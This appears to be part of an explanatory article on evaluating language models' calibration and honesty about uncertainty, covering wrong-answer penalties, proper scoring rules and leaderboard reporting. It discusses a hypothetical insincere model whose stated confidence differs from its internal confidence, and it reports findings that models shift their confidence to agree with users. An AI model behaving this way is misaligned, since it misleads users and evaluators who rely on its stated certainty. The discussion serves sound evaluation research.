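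The next table gives the missing percentages, calculated from the published ones. The figures for Claude are upper limits because no model at the launch had an accuracy above 39%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | at most 39% | at most 34% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | about −10 |

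GPT-5 was one of the two most accurate models at the launch, but it had a negative index because it gave wrong answers, rather than declining, on about four fifths of the questions it didn't get right. Only four of the 40 models that The Decoder counted had a positive index. A program that declined every question would have scored zero, matching or beating the other 36.

The one-point penalty suits people who want an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A three-point penalty would suit people who want an answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. With the same answers, the larger penalty would move Claude 4.1 Opus, at no worse than −64, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, at about −67. The models might have declined more often if they had known about the larger penalty, so a fair test would state it in the prompt.

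Accuracy and the index sometimes favor the same model. On a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 first on both, with 65% right and an index of 43. The same page ranks models by hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the questions it didn't get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve that by declining almost every question, so a low hallucination rate, like a low ECE, doesn't show that a model knows much.

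A test with a single penalty also cannot distinguish a model that is 51% sure from one that is 99% sure, since both should answer. To use more of that information, an evaluator can ask for a probability p and work out what the model would have done at every threshold, answering whenever p is above t. Let a right answer earn 1 − t and a wrong one lose t, which keeps the two in the same proportion. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then

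right answer: ∫ (1 − t) dt from 0 to p = p − p²/2

wrong answer: −∫ t dt from 0 to p = −p²/2.

With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both lines equal

½ [y − (p − y)²].

This score is half the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training. It rewards both correct answers and well-judged confidence. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores zero, the same as declining to answer.

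### What an honesty test measures

A test described as measuring "honesty about uncertainty" may measure how often the model is right at each confidence level, whether its stated confidence matches its internal confidence, or how much knowledge it has. In the next table, each of three invented models gives the same confidence on every question. We assume for now that researchers can read each model's internal confidence.

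| Model | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere but overconfident | 95% | 95% | 70% | 0.273 |
| Calibrated but insincere | 95% | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Sincere, calibrated and ignorant | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

The model with the least knowledge has the best Brier score and would also have the best log score. The insincere model has a calibration error of zero. Training on a proper score could produce such a model, because it rewards statements that match outcomes, whatever the model represents internally.

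To test whether stated confidence matches the frequency of right answers, an evaluator needs a measure of calibration alone, such as Murphy's reliability term, ECE or Ferrer and Ramos's calibration loss. Accuracy measures how much the model knows. Murphy's resolution term and the AUC measure whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. All three models in the table fail to do this.

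Testing whether a model says what it internally represents requires comparing its statements with a measure of its internal confidence, because scores that compare statements with outcomes can't show this. For that measure, researchers often use the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the result depends on which words researchers count and how they adjust for length. A model may also split its probability between two phrasings of the same answer and appear less sure than it is. A gap between internal and stated confidence is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of dishonesty.

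Evaluators can also test whether a model's confidence changes with something that should not affect it, such as who gave the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. They also warn that training on human feedback can lead models to shift their confidence to agree with the user. A calibration score averaged over ordinary questions could miss both effects.

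Tests can also use questions for which the right level of uncertainty is known. In Typedbench, Sharma and colleagues removed the line that determined a support ticket's priority, which left two levels equally plausible. An ideal model would give each about 50%. The commercial model Jev still gave its preferred level 89% on average, while models from the open Kev family gave between 28% and 51%. Jev had been underconfident on every question type in the main calibration test, so an overall calibration figure would not have revealed its overconfidence when key information was missing.

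### What to report

The most common advice is to choose the score before seeing the results. Merkle and Steyvers write that proper scoring rules encourage honesty in the forecaster but "place much less constraint" on the person who picks the rule. A developer who can choose among strictly proper rules after seeing the results can often find one that ranks its own model first. Anyone using the log score should also state the probability floor in advance, since it can determine a ranking too.

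*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives a related reason for choosing the score in advance. When forecasters give a single number, comparisons can be "grossly misguided" unless the score matches what they were asked for. For example, a forecaster asked to predict the average of a lopsided quantity will look bad under absolute error, which rewards the median. Similarly, a model asked for its honest confidence shouldn't be graded with a score that rewards a yes/no decision.

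A proper score is more informative when the evaluator also reports its calibration and resolution parts. For the two models that looked for bugs, the parts of the Brier score are as follows.

| Model | Brier score | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.145 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Bold | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.006 | 0.039 |

The cautious model is perfectly calibrated on these changes, but the bold one separates buggy code from sound code much better. A developer can see from the table, but not from the total scores alone, that the bold model needs its probabilities corrected and the cautious model needs more information.

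Reporting results at several thresholds lets users look up the one that matters to them. Sharma and colleagues similarly calculate the cost of 10,000 decisions under different penalties, comparing a program that always acts on the model's top answer with one that uses the model's probabilities to minimize expected cost. When the two kinds of mistake had unequal costs, using Jev's probabilities could be worse than following its top answer.

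Underconfidence can lead to a bad decision even when the model's top answer is right. Suppose a ticket has a 90% chance of being routine and a 10% chance of being urgent, but the model assigns probabilities of 55% and 45%. Treating an urgent ticket as routine carries a loss of 2, and the opposite mistake carries a loss of 1. Under the model's probabilities, the expected loss is 0.90 for "routine" and 0.55 for "urgent", so a program that minimizes expected loss treats the ticket as urgent. Under the true probabilities, the expected loss is 0.20 for "routine" and 0.90 for "urgent", so the program should have treated it as routine.

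Comparisons between models also need an interval for the difference in their scores on the same questions, because readers can miss a real difference if they see only a separate interval for each model. Typedbench calculates these intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples. It also publishes the Brier score with Murphy's decomposition, log loss with its floor, and ECE with the value expected from chance, so it is a good example for other benchmarks.

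Its results also show that rewording the same rule changed Jev's accuracy on ticket priority by up to 24 percentage points. Stated confidence is sensitive to wording too, so a ranking based on a single prompt may reflect how well that prompt happens to suit each model.

Researchers disagree about what a leaderboard should show. Du would always include the log score, while Merkle and Steyvers prefer a scoring rule suited to the subject, or a graph of results across many rules. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration column beside the main score, and want reviewers to treat leaving it out as a flaw in a paper's methods. Ferrer and Ramos would compare finished systems using only a proper score.

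Kalai and colleagues would change the main score so that a confident mistake scores lower than "I don't know". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this compatible with their own proposal, a separate calibration column. Developers competing for first place can ignore a column that doesn't count towards the ranking, but a penalty for wrong answers would affect the score they are ranked on. The penalty measures only whether a model answers at the right times, so users who rely on the model's stated percentages would still need the calibration column.
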